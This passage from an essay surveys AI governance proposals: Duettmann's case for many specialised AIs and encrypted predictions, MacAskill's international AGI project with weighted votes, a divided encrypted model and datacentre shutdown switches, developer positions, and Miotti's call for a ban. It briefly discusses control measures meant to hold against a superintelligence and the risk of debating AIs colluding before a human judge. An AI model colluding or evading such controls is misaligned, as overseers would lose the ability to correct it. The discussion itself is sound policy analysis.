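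More modestly, Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute thinks people have neglected the possibility of a world with several AIs, partly because they overlook the dangers of a single project, and that it might prove the lesser evil. She doesn't claim that such a world is necessarily better or more likely than one with a single AI. Her case depends less on today's competition continuing than on technology that engineers could deliberately build. Some of it would make agreements easier to keep, and some would make AIs more varied and less independent. For example, many research AIs, each excellent in a narrow field, might do much of the work that people now expect from one general system.

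Duettmann also discusses encrypting an AI so that it could make only encrypted predictions. A person would hold the key and decide which predictions to read. She concedes that this isn't yet practical for large systems.

Her proposals depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. With more time, small developers could catch up and engineers could finish the protective tools. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, most of these tools may not exist. Her case would also weaken if general AIs proved so much more useful than specialised ones that hardly anyone chose the specialised ones. A reader of her essay added that variety helps when two AIs debate in front of a human judge, because the judge has less reason to suspect them of colluding if their designs are unrelated.

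### The case for one authority

MacAskill makes the most detailed recent case for one controlled project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively calls an international project "the most desirable feasible proposal to govern the transition to superintelligence". A temporary monopoly would give the project's developers "breathing space" to slow down while AI was improving fastest, when he thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. They could also ban the most dangerous uses and more easily protect the models from theft. Because several countries would share control, no single country would end up ruling the world.

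In his proposal, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so nobody could use it unless two thirds of them agreed. The leaders of every founding country could also shut down the datacentres. Countries outside the project would get benefits, including a share of the profits, if they stopped training their own frontier models.

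These rules would stop the United States from making major decisions alone, but it could still block any of them, because the other members together would have only 48 percent of the votes. Half the computing power would also be on American soil. The shutdown switches and the divided model are meant to prevent an American takeover, and they would have to keep working against a superintelligence the project had built.

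MacAskill worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power, and isn't confident that an international project would be better than well-regulated private companies. In an earlier note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson leaned against merging the Western projects and argued that no one should be very confident that a merger would be good. The two positions are closer than they look. A merged project run by one government and a project run by ten are both a single pole, but they differ in who directs the AI. In *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar favour a coalition because its member governments could resist any one of them that became authoritarian.

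They prefer a coalition of democracies to a worldwide vote, partly because of a survey in 24 countries. In that survey, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project. They also want the arrangement to be temporary. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for permanent rules within five years after AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, though, the project might be so powerful that the other countries would have nothing to bargain with.

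*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) bases its case for a unified project on the race between AI developers, who want to slow down and spend more on safety, or say they do, but fear that others would overtake them. A shared project would let them choose a safer pace. The paper accepts that this would require perhaps unprecedented coordination, and that the project "could become a powerful entity in comparison to a single signatory state". The argument depends on how much of the danger comes from racing. If alignment were as hard as MIRI thinks, a slower pace might not be enough.

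Leading developers now mostly favour common rules for separate companies. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that governments might set up a project that many existing efforts would join. In February 2026, Altman told a summit in India that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* opposes a race with one winner and proposes shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which could be relaxed as safety methods improved. Altman attributes the idea of merging the laboratories to Hassabis, but in July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would review the most capable models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily, according to Business Standard's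 *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. These companies would lose their independence in a merger, so their preference for competition is weak evidence that competition is safer.

An authority could also forbid superintelligence instead of building it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". Miotti, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide while other AI development continues. This position assumes that alignment is very hard and that one superintelligence anywhere would be enough to endanger everyone. It also depends on how long governments could enforce a ban. A ban with a 2 percent chance of failing each year would more likely than not fail within 35 years. The choice between one superintelligence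 and several would then return, though it might be easier if researchers had made progress on alignment in the meantime.
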